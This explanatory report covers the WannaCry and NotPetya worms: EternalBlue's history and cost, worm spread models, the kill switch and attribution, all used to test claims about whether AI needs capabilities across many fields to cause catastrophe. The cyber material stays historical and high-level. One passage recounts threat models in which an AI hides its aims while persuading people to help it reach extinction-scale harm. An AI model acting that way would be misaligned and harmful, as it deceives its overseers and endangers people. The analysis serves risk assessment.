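# WannaCry, NotPetya and the scale of harm from software attacks alone

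## Computer worms, single-domain attacks and the claim at issue

WannaCry and NotPetya were malicious programs that spread through computer networks worldwide in May and June 2017. WannaCry encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of machines within days and demanded payment for the key. Its victims included hospitals in England's National Health Service. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, but it also destroyed data at multinational firms such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion. They think these were plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever.

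WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without a person's help. Nobody had to physically break into a hospital or bribe a port manager to spread them. The two attacks therefore come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some writers hold that very large harms require an attacker with many different kinds of skill.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and payloads

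A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks that, as Halstead and Righetti point out, require different skills.

Exploits vary in what they give an attacker. Some help only a person who already has an account on the machine and wants more privileges, or permissions to change things. Others break out of a sandbox, a walled-off part of the system where untrusted code can run. The useful kind for a worm is remote code execution, which lets the attacker run a program of their choosing on a distant machine. Halstead and Righetti reserve the term "elite exploit" for one that needs no action from the user (not even a click), allows remote code execution, runs with an administrator's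 privileges or higher, and works on more than ten million systems. Both of the 2017 worms used an elite exploit called EternalBlue, which came from a leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools.

A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. A vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about is called a "zero-day", and no patch for it can exist. Once the vendor finds out, it needs time to write the patch, and users then need more time, often much more, to install it. Attackers can be very successful between the patch's release and its installation. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a patch for the vulnerability behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been available for months before either worm struck.

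The payload is the part of a worm that does the harm, rather than the part that spreads it. In ransomware, the payload encrypts files and the attacker sells the key. In a wiper, it destroys data and leaves no working means of recovery. A worm can also do damage without such a payload. The Melissa worm of 1999 left data alone, but its copies produced so much traffic that networks shut down. Estimating a worm's cost therefore requires assessing separately how far it spreads and what it does to each machine.

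### Worms, viruses and hand-run intrusions

In everyday speech "virus" covers all of this, but the technical usage is narrower. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) define a virus as something that inserts copies of itself into other programs or files, and often starts only when a user opens one of them. A worm is a complete program that usually runs without the user doing anything, though they also count email worms, some of which spread only if the recipient opens an attachment. Network service worms are more dangerous and get in through a flaw in a service that is already listening for connections. Souppaya and Scarfone also warn that the old categories had become much less useful by 2013, because most malware mixed several methods.

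The distinction between worms and viruses still matters for speed. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) observes that worms typically infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than viruses because they don't have to wait for a person to act, while people clean up both at about the same pace.

In 1982, Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox PARC, took the word "worm" from a "tapeworm" program in a John Brunner novel and used it for maintenance programs that moved around a local network. The first well-known worm to spread by exploiting vulnerabilities appeared in 1988 and infected several thousand machines. According to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that reached thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this too difficult for most of them, and states have carried out the recent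 major attacks.

Microsoft's *Human-operated ransomware attacks* (2020) contrasts self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya with "hands-on-keyboard" attacks, in which intruders steal passwords, study the network, adapt to what they find and choose when to launch the ransomware. One ransomware program it describes, Doppelpaymer, could not spread by itself, so its operators used stolen administrator accounts to move it from machine to machine. Another group hit three or four organisations a week, which is fast for human intruders but very slow compared with a worm.

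A human intruder has to spend time on each new victim, whereas a worm's author does the work once, and further infections come at what Guan and colleagues call near-zero marginal cost. But a conventional worm is less flexible than a human intruder, because it carries a fixed set of methods chosen before release and has no way to generate new ones if those fail. So far, closing the holes those methods exploit has been enough to interrupt such a worm.

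### How a worm grows

The simplest model of a worm's spread comes from epidemiology. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let *b* be the number of new machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the very start, when nearly all the others are still clean. Then

di/dt = b·i·(1 − i)

The left side is the speed at which the infected share grows. On the right, *b·i* says that more infected machines means more machines out looking for victims. The factor (1 − *i*) says that as the infection spreads, more and more of the machines they find already have the worm. Early on (1 − *i*) is close to one and growth is exponential. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines have the worm, and after that it slows because few are left to infect. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

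i(t) = e^(b(t − T)) / (1 + e^(b(t − T)))

where *T* is the moment the worm reaches the halfway point.

The curve fits at least one real outbreak quite well. Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers on July 19, 2001, and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the equation to the hourly rate of attempts logged on one organisation's network and got a *b* of about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles roughly every 23 minutes early on. Starting from a single machine in a population of 360,000, the equation takes about four and a half hours to reach 1 percent, when hardly anyone would have noticed, and only about five more to reach 99 percent. It gives a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. Moore and colleagues report a peak of about 2,000, which is fairly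 close for such a crude model.

The model describes an average worm, and a particular outbreak can spread much faster if a few chance infections in the first minutes compound. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines on average, but a defender who wanted to be covered in 95 of the 100 runs had to plan for 80 percent.

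Patching enters through *b*. For a worm that tries internet addresses at random, Moore and colleagues write

b = r·N / 2³²

where *r* is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per hour, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses in the older numbering system that the internet used at the time. With 360,000 vulnerable servers, about one address in 12,000 held a target. Each patched machine drops out of *N*. So if administrators patch half the machines before the outbreak, the worm has half as many to infect and also takes twice as long over each doubling, because more of its attempts hit nothing.

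Code Red happened to provide a test of this. A condition in its code, called a kill switch, made it stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time, at the end of its first day. It started again on August 1, but this time Staniford and colleagues found a *b* of about 0.7, which lengthens the early doubling time from 23 minutes to about an hour. Since the worm's code had not changed, they inferred that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime.

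That work took eleven days, however, and the worm had spread in less than one. Writing and testing a patch usually takes days as well. Moore and colleagues report that thousands of machines still lacked the Code Red fix six weeks later. Patches therefore help most when people install them before the worm arrives. The equation has no term for recovery, so with any *b* above zero the worm eventually reaches every machine that stays vulnerable. A lower *b* slows the spread, which helps only if people use the extra time to protect their machines.

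A firewall leaves the flaw in place but blocks chosen kinds of traffic between networks, so the worm cannot reach it. One can treat this as a further cut in *b*, though it breaks the equation's assumption that any machine can reach any other. Firewalls divide the network into compartments, each with its own curve, and the worm has to get into each one separately. A company whose only firewall is at its outer edge is a single compartment, so a worm that gets past that firewall can reach every machine inside. During the Code Red outbreak, administrators blocked web traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded from their simulations that blocking could prevent a widespread infection only if it started automatically within minutes and covered nearly all the paths across the internet. The Slammer worm of 2003 soon showed that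 even a response within minutes could be too slow.

### Means and effects

A single-domain attack uses means from only one field, here software, regardless of its physical effects. A cross-domain attack must combine capabilities from several fields, such as software, biology, logistics and persuasion, to work.

Some cyberattacks are cross-domain rather than single-domain. Halstead and Righetti grade attackers by the operations they can mount, and the second-highest grade corresponds to about a hundred people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million, with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations. An operation that needs all three is cross-domain, even if its last step is a piece of code. Halstead and Righetti also say that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure generally depend on a much broader set of capabilities than data-destroying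 worms do. Email worms that spread only when people open an attachment are borderline, because they depend on a little persuasion.

The definition does not specify who is harmed or how. When a worm encrypts a hospital's computers, surgeons cancel operations. When it wipes a shipping company's computers, cranes stand idle and lorries queue at the gate. The attacker needs no knowledge of medicine or freight to cause these effects. The hospital and the shipping company already depend on their computers, so the attacker only has to break the computers.

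An attack that uses only software can do harm in many other domains. NotPetya disrupted ports and drug production, but it was still a single-domain attack because its methods were confined to software. A rough test is whether software specialists could carry out the attack without anyone else on the team. A worm that spreads through an elite exploit passes this test, but a plan that needs an agent to carry a device into a locked building fails it.

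### The claim

WannaCry and NotPetya are supposed to refute the claim that catastrophic harm requires chaining together capabilities from several domains, so that an attacker who excels in only one will fail. In debates about AI, people use this claim to argue that only a general AI, competent in many fields, could mount a catastrophic attack or defend against one. If they are right, narrow AI systems are fairly safe to build but not much use for defense.

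Michael Vermeer of RAND gave a strong version of the attack half in Scientific American in 2025. His team looked at how an AI might cause human extinction and concluded that it would need four things to succeed: that objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describe a similar chain, from planning and acquiring skills, through bribery, hacking and the manipulation of public opinion, to something like an engineered bioweapon. For the defence half, the online essay *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* holds that a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, though its author suspects that this is too strong. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate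 Humanity?* (2026) denies that every harmful outcome requires broad excellence.

These writers do not all mean the same scale of harm. Vermeer writes about extinction. Rules and company policies on AI use much lower, varying thresholds. Halstead and Righetti cite a California law, SB 53, with a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, and an OpenAI policy that tracks capabilities able to cause more than $100 billion. By their estimates, WannaCry roughly meets the California threshold, while NotPetya caused ten times that amount, or about a tenth of OpenAI's threshold.

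## EternalBlue, the leaked exploit behind both worms

EternalBlue began as an espionage tool of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had it by 2012 at the latest. In a 2019 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, three former NSA operators said that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw in Microsoft's software and writing the code to exploit it. Early versions crashed computers so often that analysts called it EternalBluescreen, and a crash could alert the target. It later became reliable, and the agency used it in intelligence and counterterrorism work. Former employees said that the NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years and never seriously considered telling Microsoft.

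A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue along with many other NSA tools, and began selling and leaking the collection in 2016. *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers* (Schneier, 2017) cites an estimate, based on the files' timestamps, that the tools were stolen in 2012 or 2013. If so, someone outside the agency may have had EternalBlue for about four years before the public did.

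The NSA knew of the breach by early 2017 and warned Microsoft, which released a patch called MS17-010 on March 14. Two days later, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a US government notice, urged users to install it. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14, as part of a release that CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) describes as a large set of tools for attacking Microsoft products. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) responded that the company had already fixed most of the flaws involved. MS17-010 dealt with EternalBlue and three related exploits, so EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when it became public.

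WannaCry struck on May 12. NotPetya struck on June 27, almost two and a half months after the leak. Writers often give these intervals loosely. Halstead and Righetti, for example, put both attacks within two months of the leak.

| Event | Date in 2017 | Days since the patch | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft releases MS17-010 | March 14 | 0 | – |
| Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | April 14 | 31 | 0 |
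| WannaCry | May 12 | 59 | 28 |
| NotPetya | June 27 | 105 | 74 |

NotPetya's victims therefore had 46 days longer to patch than WannaCry's, and they had just seen what the flaw could do.

These intervals don't measure how long the attackers spent on the worms. In Halstead and Righetti's timeline, work on NotPetya began in December 2016, and its makers may have had the NSA exploits by February, two months before the leak. On February 9, security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that had no means of spreading. If its makers first got EternalBlue from the leak, they needed at most 28 days to turn ordinary ransomware into a worm.

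### Why a flaw in file sharing suited a worm

EternalBlue exploited flaws in how Windows handled Server Message Block version 1 (SMBv1), a set of rules dating from 1983 that computers use to share files over a network. A computer that shares files has to listen for requests from other computers. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), an attacker could make such a computer run their code by sending it specially crafted messages.

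EternalBlue didn't require a password, and nobody had to open a file or click a link, so it could take over an unattended server.

The attacker's code then ran with system-level privileges, the highest in Windows. Halstead and Righetti explain that malware confined to a single sandboxed program can do little damage, while malware with an ordinary user's privileges can encrypt that person's files but often not the backups. System-level privileges give it access to the backups and to the files Windows needs to start. They also make it easier for a worm to spread through the rest of a local network.

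SMBv1 was widespread. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that about 400 million systems were vulnerable before the patch, over a thousand times as many as Code Red infected in 2001. Many of them accepted file-sharing connections directly from the internet. Others were behind a company firewall, which gave little protection once a worm got inside the network.

### What such an exploit costs

Halstead and Righetti argue that elite exploits are the main bottleneck for destructive worms. They hypothesize that making such an exploit is substantially harder than all the other tasks combined. They estimate that EternalBlue cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million to develop.

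The estimate takes a salary of $130,000 in 2012 dollars and multiplies it by 1.4 for the employer's other costs, which gives $182,000 per analyst for a year's work. The one-year figure comes from the anonymous former operators. The number of NSA analysts is a guess, so the estimate is given as $182,000 for one, $546,000 for three and $910,000 for five. In 2026 dollars each figure would be about 1.4 times as high. The estimate also leaves out any searches that found nothing, so the real cost of obtaining an exploit like this may well be higher.

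Market prices provide separate evidence. Brokers who buy exploits and resell them to governments pay about $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. Software companies offer $100,000 to $1 million for reports of comparable exploits that work on a single kind of device. Because EternalBlue worked on so many systems, Halstead and Righetti think it would be worth millions today, plausibly around $10 million.

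An exploit's price gives only an upper limit on what it cost to make, but it is also evidence about supply. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If many of them could write elite exploits, they would sell them and the price would collapse. Instead, the highest price offered by the broker Crowdfense has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, though some of that increase may have come from exploits becoming more profitable to use rather than harder to write.

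Apart from the exploit, the parts of a worm are cheap to buy. Halstead and Righetti report that payloads comparable to those in WannaCry and NotPetya now sell for about $1,000, and that the rest of the software was free. Their case is weaker on labour. They suppose that one to five hackers worked on WannaCry for three to five months, or 3 to 25 person-months in total, with a middle estimate of 12. By the same method, they estimate that EternalBlue took 12 to 60 person-months, with a middle estimate of 36. The middle estimate for the exploit is therefore about three times that for WannaCry, but the two ranges overlap.

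Counting person-months treats everyone's time as equal, though, and few people can find a flaw like this. A serious criminal group could raise the money but would have more trouble finding the analysts. Halstead and Righetti's own grading of attackers gives a ten-person group a budget of up to $1 million for one operation, which would have covered even the highest estimate for EternalBlue.

EternalBlue would also be harder to replicate today. With that single exploit, an attacker could take full control of a machine by sending it a network message. On a modern system, an attacker's code usually starts in a sandbox with few privileges, and the attacker needs further exploits to escape. Halstead and Righetti, drawing on a Google report, say that matching EternalBlue would now probably require a chain of three or four exploits.

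More recent evidence is mixed. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to sort through Google's database of zero-day exploits that attackers had actually used. They found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. The developers were the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies and one prize-winning independent researcher. That list of developers supports the view that few people can do this work, but the jump in 2025 doesn't fit well with the idea that the work keeps getting harder. The numbers are small, and many exploits stay secret for years.

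All these costs also date from a time when people did most of the work. Halstead and Righetti say that AI models' ability to write exploits improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An attacker with unrestricted access to such a model might not need a team of analysts with rare skills to work for a year.

### What the leak shows

The leak was a natural experiment in which an exploit that had taken the NSA almost a year to make suddenly became available to anyone who could download it. In the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks since 2009. Both came within eleven weeks of the leak, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

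Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for why the attackers used leaked exploits. North Korea, which launched WannaCry, or Russia, which launched NotPetya, may have been unable to make an elite exploit, so the leak gave them one. Or they may already have had elite exploits but were saving them for espionage, because using an exploit in a worm reveals it to everyone and the vendor then patches the flaw. They had no such reason to save the leaked exploits, since Microsoft had already patched the flaws. Halstead and Righetti think that Russia could probably make its own elite exploits and that North Korea probably couldn't. If they are right, only WannaCry is a clear case of a weaker attacker receiving a capability it had not built. NotPetya is also weaker evidence because it could spread to patched machines using stolen passwords.

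On either explanation, elite exploits were scarce, even for states. But if the exploit was the main thing missing, one would expect more people to have used it for a destructive worm. By Halstead and Righetti's figures, there were about a million hobbyist hackers in addition to the professionals, and none of the hobbyists launched anything like WannaCry.

Halstead and Righetti argue that turning the leaked exploit into a worm still took real skill. Even North Korea's state hackers made many errors in WannaCry's code. Halstead and Righetti infer that most or all of the individuals and groups who would have released such a worm could not build one in the month or two after the leak.

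Criminals' use of the leaked tools suggests that willingness mattered at least as much. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the tools had already infected more than 400,000 computers before WannaCry appeared. The Hacker News describes a criminal network called Smominru, active since at least May 2017, that used EternalBlue to infect more than 526,000 Windows computers and secretly mine millions of dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency Monero for its operator. That is about as many machines as a major worm might reach. The operator could have bought a destructive payload for very little, but wiping the computers would have ended the income. Smominru shows that criminals could use the exploit on a very large scale, but it doesn't prove that its operator could have made WannaCry, because building such a network over months is easier than releasing a worm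 that does it in hours.

EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak, is a closer comparison. It used seven of the NSA tools, while WannaCry used two, and some observers thought it was the more complex worm. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it. Nobody knows how skilled the developer was or whether several people were involved. Still, someone could evidently build a worm of this kind and chose not to do damage with it, a choice similar to the one the NSA had made for five years.

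Attackers were also short of time. The patch was a month old when the exploit became public, and Halstead and Righetti think most systems would have had it within several months. A worm that took half a year to write would have had far fewer vulnerable machines to infect. The exploit remained useful for smaller attacks. In 2019, according to the NZ Herald, hundreds of thousands of computers were still unprotected, and intruders were using EternalBlue against Middle Eastern governments and American cities.

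The leak led to few destructive worms, but those few caused billions of dollars in damage. The limits on other attackers also give little support to the idea that an attacker needs expertise in several fields. Writing a reliable worm is also a software skill, and an attacker who is unwilling to use one doesn't lack expertise in biology or logistics.

### The dispute over stockpiling

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for hoarding vulnerabilities. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the theft of the exploit to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. He wanted governments to report vulnerabilities to vendors rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. He accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for dealing with attacks on its products and said customers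 had to install updates.

The US government's position was that it should disclose some vulnerabilities and keep others secret. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended this in November 2017 in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. In this process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the vendor about each newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for intelligence and law enforcement. Joyce thought that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since other countries would keep theirs. He added that American disclosures were unlikely to close the holes adversaries were using, and he denied that the government had "massive stockpiles".

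EternalBlue partly supports Joyce on the second point. According to Schneier, the stolen collection contained five serious Windows zero-days, and nobody else had independently discovered four of them, including EternalBlue. Earlier disclosure would therefore have deprived the NSA of a useful tool without closing a hole that others were known to have found. But the harm came from theft, and earlier disclosure would have protected people against that. Joyce's answer was that the government must guard its exploits as carefully as the military guards its weapons. The NSA had failed to do this, possibly more than once. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that an espionage group was using tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team widely linked to the NSA, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers' leak. The espionage group's versions differed from the leaked ones, so it may have got them some other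 way.

Outsiders still have difficulty judging how many vulnerabilities the government keeps. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, including ten from earlier years that officials had reconsidered. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the government did not say how many it had found that year and kept.

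## WannaCry: how it spread and how it was stopped

WannaCry started spreading on the morning of Friday, May 12, 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. It spread unchecked for almost seven hours, until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that the worm tried to contact. After that, most new copies shut down before encrypting anything.

### May 12, hour by hour

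Every copy of WannaCry tried to reach that address as soon as it ran. Lee, Mercer and colleagues, of Cisco's Talos security group, report that Cisco saw the first of these requests at 07:24 UTC. Scanning of their honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attacks, increased shortly before 09:00.

Recorded Future's *What Is WannaCry?* says that reports began circulating on Twitter at about 11:00. The first companies named were in Spain, including the telecoms firm Telefónica. A Spanish response team had warned of numerous WannaCry ransomware attacks a week earlier, on May 5.

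Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, was on holiday that week. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he recalls checking a British threat-sharing platform in the morning and seeing nothing significant. When he got back from lunch at about 13:30 UTC, it was full of posts about infected health service systems across the country. So many simultaneous infections made him doubt that people were spreading the malware by opening emails. He obtained a copy, ran it on a test machine, saw it look up an unregistered address and promptly registered the address.

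Salim Neino, the chief executive of Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, later told Congress that the address was discovered at about 10 a.m. Eastern time (14:00 UTC) and then registered (Neino, 2017, *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*). That is a little over six and a half hours after Cisco's first recorded request, a gap that Halstead and Righetti round to seven hours.

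Hutchins did not yet know that he had stopped anything. He routinely registered unclaimed addresses, several thousand in the previous year, to count infected machines and warn their owners. At about 17:23 UTC he asked an employee to check whether the worm's address would change over time. Five minutes later the employee told him that registering it had set off the encryption. Another researcher had just tweeted the opposite. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice, and it encrypted his test files only when the address was blocked.

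By Sunday the European police agency Europol had counted more than 200,000 victims in over 150 countries. *Growing global cyberattack hits 200,000 victims so far* (Millard, 2017) lists the French carmaker Renault and Russia's interior ministry among them. In Germany, the ransom note appeared on Deutsche Bahn's railway station displays.

Europol feared a second surge when people went back to work on Monday, but it did not come. The antivirus company Kaspersky reported in Information Security Buzz that its customers faced about 3,000 attempted attacks in the first hour on Friday, but only about 500 from 06:00 UTC on Monday until it published its update.

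### The parts of the worm

Lee and colleagues describe how an infected computer simultaneously searched the addresses on its local network and random addresses across the internet. The random search carried WannaCry from one organisation to another, where the local search then spread it to other computers.

When the worm found a vulnerable machine, it used EternalBlue to plant DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak, and then installed a copy of itself through it. If an earlier intruder had left DoublePulsar on the machine, WannaCry used the existing backdoor.

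The new copy checked the web address. If it got no answer, it set itself up to restart whenever Windows did, began its own searches and launched the ransomware. The ransomware encrypted files on every drive it could find, including shared network drives and plugged-in storage, and deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps automatically. CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*, an entry in a cyber law database, says the ransomware looked for 176 file types.

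A ransom note then demanded $300 in Bitcoin. The price doubled after three days, and the note threatened to delete the files after seven. CCDCOE cites Symantec's assessment that the program could not carry out this threat.

Lee and colleagues thought that different people had probably written the ransomware and the worm that spread it. Because the two were separate modules, the same worm could have delivered a different payload.

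### Windows XP and Windows 7

Windows XP looked like the obvious weak point because Microsoft had stopped releasing security updates for it in 2014 and many organisations still used it. Microsoft issued an emergency patch for XP during the outbreak.

WannaCry spread poorly to Windows XP machines. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a post published two weeks after the outbreak, describes attempts to infect several test machines over a network. Two versions of XP resisted infection, though one sometimes crashed. Even when the researchers installed DoublePulsar by hand, the XP machines crashed and restarted without becoming infected. A Windows 7 machine became infected, but only after several attempts. EternalBlue did not always succeed, and WannaCry stopped trying an address after five failures. The ransomware still worked normally on XP if someone ran it directly on the machine.

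In a Kaspersky count cited in the online article *WannaCry ransomware attack*, about 98 percent of the affected computers ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1 percent ran XP, which is consistent with these tests. Kaspersky could see only some of the victims, but the gap is so large that XP is unlikely to have mattered much. Microsoft still supported Windows 7, so most victims could have installed the March patch in time, though some had reasons to delay, such as fear of breaking other software.

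### How many machines?

Published counts of WannaCry's victims vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. The table draws on the security firms LogRhythm (*WannaCry*) and Gigamon (2017), Europol, MalwareTech (*Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy*, 2017), and Kryptos Logic and its chief executive.

| Date in 2017 | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, about 4 p.m. | 36,000 | Reported detections |
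| May 13 | 75,000 | Systems reported infected |
| May 14 | 200,000 | Victims, according to Europol |
| May 19 | 416,989 | Connections to the registered address, leaving out web browsers |
| Late May | 727,000 | Internet addresses of likely victims over about two weeks |
| June 15 | 1–2 million | Neino's estimate of systems affected before the registration |

Kryptos Logic thought the 200,000 figure probably came from its own records of connections to the registered address. If so, most of the machines counted escaped encryption. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher quoted by Newswise, objected at the time that the malware had shut itself down on any computer that reached the address. Hutchins likewise described almost all of his 416,989 connections as infections that the address had stopped.

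The records can't show directly how many machines WannaCry encrypted in the first seven hours, because nobody was collecting connections yet. Some of those machines appeared later, since each one contacted the web address again when it restarted. Others never appeared because their company's network sent web traffic through an intermediary server, which the worm did not use when it checked the address. Counting internet addresses is also a poor way to count computers, because a whole office can share one address and a single laptop can use several in a week.

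Kryptos Logic's estimates are hard to reconcile. In May it estimated that the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the registration. Three weeks later Neino told Congress that the worm might have affected one to two million in the same period. The company extrapolated both figures from what it saw after the registration. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives a commonly repeated total of more than 300,000 computers and says the worm infected them within hours. A few hundred thousand is a reasonable guess for the number encrypted.

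### How the kill switch worked

The worm tried to reach the address and carried on only if it failed. Before May 12 the address did not exist, so this attempt always failed and the attack went ahead. Once Hutchins had registered the address and pointed it at a server, the worm exited on any machine that could reach that server.

The worm kept breaking into computers after the address was registered. Copies that were already running kept looking for new targets for up to 24 hours, or until their machine restarted, and EternalBlue still worked on unpatched computers. But each new copy checked the address, got an answer and exited before encrypting files or attacking other computers. Cisco's count of requests for the address peaked nearly ten hours after the first request and about three hours after the registration, as one would expect if break-ins were continuing.

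The kill switch could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it failed on machines that could not reach its address. During the outbreak, many people assumed that the attackers were using the address to control the worm, and some defenders blocked it. Jake Williams, an American security expert quoted in Wheeler and Alderdice's *Cyber Collateral*, called the advice to block it the most "materially damaging" that responders received. Some British hospitals had disconnected from the internet altogether, and managers refused to reconnect them even after technicians explained why they should.

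Attackers also tried to knock the server offline. The first attack came from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that had earlier disrupted major websites, and others followed over the next few days. If the server had gone down, the check would have failed and new infections would have started encrypting files again. Kryptos Logic kept the server running, later with free help from Amazon and Cloudflare.

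New versions of the worm appeared within days but hardly spread. In *WannaCry*, msuiche reports registering the address in one of them on May 14, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes registering the address in another on May 15. Kryptos Logic thought that someone with basic skills had edited the original program to insert a new address. Because that person could just as easily have removed the check, the company suspected that they had wanted researchers to find it.

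### Why was the check there?

Perhaps WannaCry's creators wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of control. They could have stopped it by registering the address, but so could anyone else who read the code.

Hutchins thought the check was a badly designed attempt to avoid analysis, and Sophos, another security company, also considers this the more likely explanation. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even one for an address that does not exist. Malware can therefore detect such a sandbox by requesting a nonexistent address, and exit to hide what it does if it gets an answer. Necurs, an older piece of malware, used a safer version of this check. It generated five random addresses and exited if all of them led to the same place. WannaCry used one fixed address, so when Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach it exited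 as if it were in a sandbox.

Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, doubts that the address was meant as either a kill switch or a sandbox test. He argues that both could have been built much better, and that WannaCry's developers should have expected to lose control of the address almost at once, because researchers were well known to register addresses they find in malware. This is a good objection if the developers were careful, but the program's other faults suggest that they weren't, which makes a failed sandbox test the more plausible of the two explanations.

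Grooten was responding to a rumour that Hutchins had planted the check himself to look like a hero. The rumour spread after the FBI arrested Hutchins in August 2017 over different malware, the Kronos banking trojan. Grooten argued that finding the address took no special insight and that if Hutchins had not registered it first, somebody else would have.

WannaCry's creators could have prevented this by registering the address themselves before the attack. A software director quoted in IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* called their failure to do so the campaign's biggest mistake. He also thought that even simple measures to disguise the code would have delayed researchers by at least a day.

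### Very little ransom

WannaCry made little money. Dark Reading's *WannaCry* reported takings of about $80,000 soon after the outbreak. At $300 each, that is around 270 payments, or fewer than one for every thousand of the 300,000 supposed victims. According to the article, this suggested that the victim count was far too high. The Conversation's *How WannaCry caused global panic* compares WannaCry with CryptoWall, which made $325 million from about 406,000 attempted infections. CryptoWall therefore made about $800 per attempt, while WannaCry made less than 50 cents.

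Dark Reading was probably right that many of the supposed victims had never seen a ransom demand. Even victims whose files were encrypted had little reason to pay. The Conversation points out that WannaCry mostly hit large organisations, which often had backups or kept their data on central servers. Most copies also displayed the same few Bitcoin addresses, so the attackers could not reliably match payments to victims, and those who paid could not count on getting a key.

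Ransomware depends on victims believing that payment works, so this was a serious flaw for a criminal business, but it did not reduce the harm.

### The case against North Korea

The first public clue came a few days after the outbreak, when security researcher Neel Mehta noticed that a February version of WannaCry shared a piece of code with Contopee, malware associated with the Lazarus group. Researchers had already linked Lazarus to North Korea, the 2014 attack on Sony and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

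Programmers often copy public code, so an overlap can mean very little. This one was more telling because the shared code, which imitated the start of a secure web connection to disguise malicious traffic, contained mistakes that a real secure connection would not. Kryptos Logic concluded that WannaCry's authors either had access to Lazarus code or had seen the technique and copied it. It thought an outsider could have copied the technique fairly easily.

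Governments became more confident over the following months that North Korea was responsible. According to Kryptos Logic's second post called *WannaCry* (December 2017), in June the NSA attributed the attack to North Korea with "moderate" confidence, in October a British security minister said that his government was "as sure as possible", and in December the United States formally blamed North Korea. The company cautioned that attackers can plant false clues and that its own infection data was not enough to identify the culprit.

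The US Justice Department published more evidence in September 2018, when it unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Prosecutors accused him of working with Lazarus for a government front company. They connected WannaCry to the Sony and Bangladesh attacks through shared code, linked email and social media accounts, and overlapping internet addresses. This evidence is much stronger than one piece of copied code, because a forger would have had to fake several kinds of link across several years. No court has tested the evidence, because Park has not stood trial.

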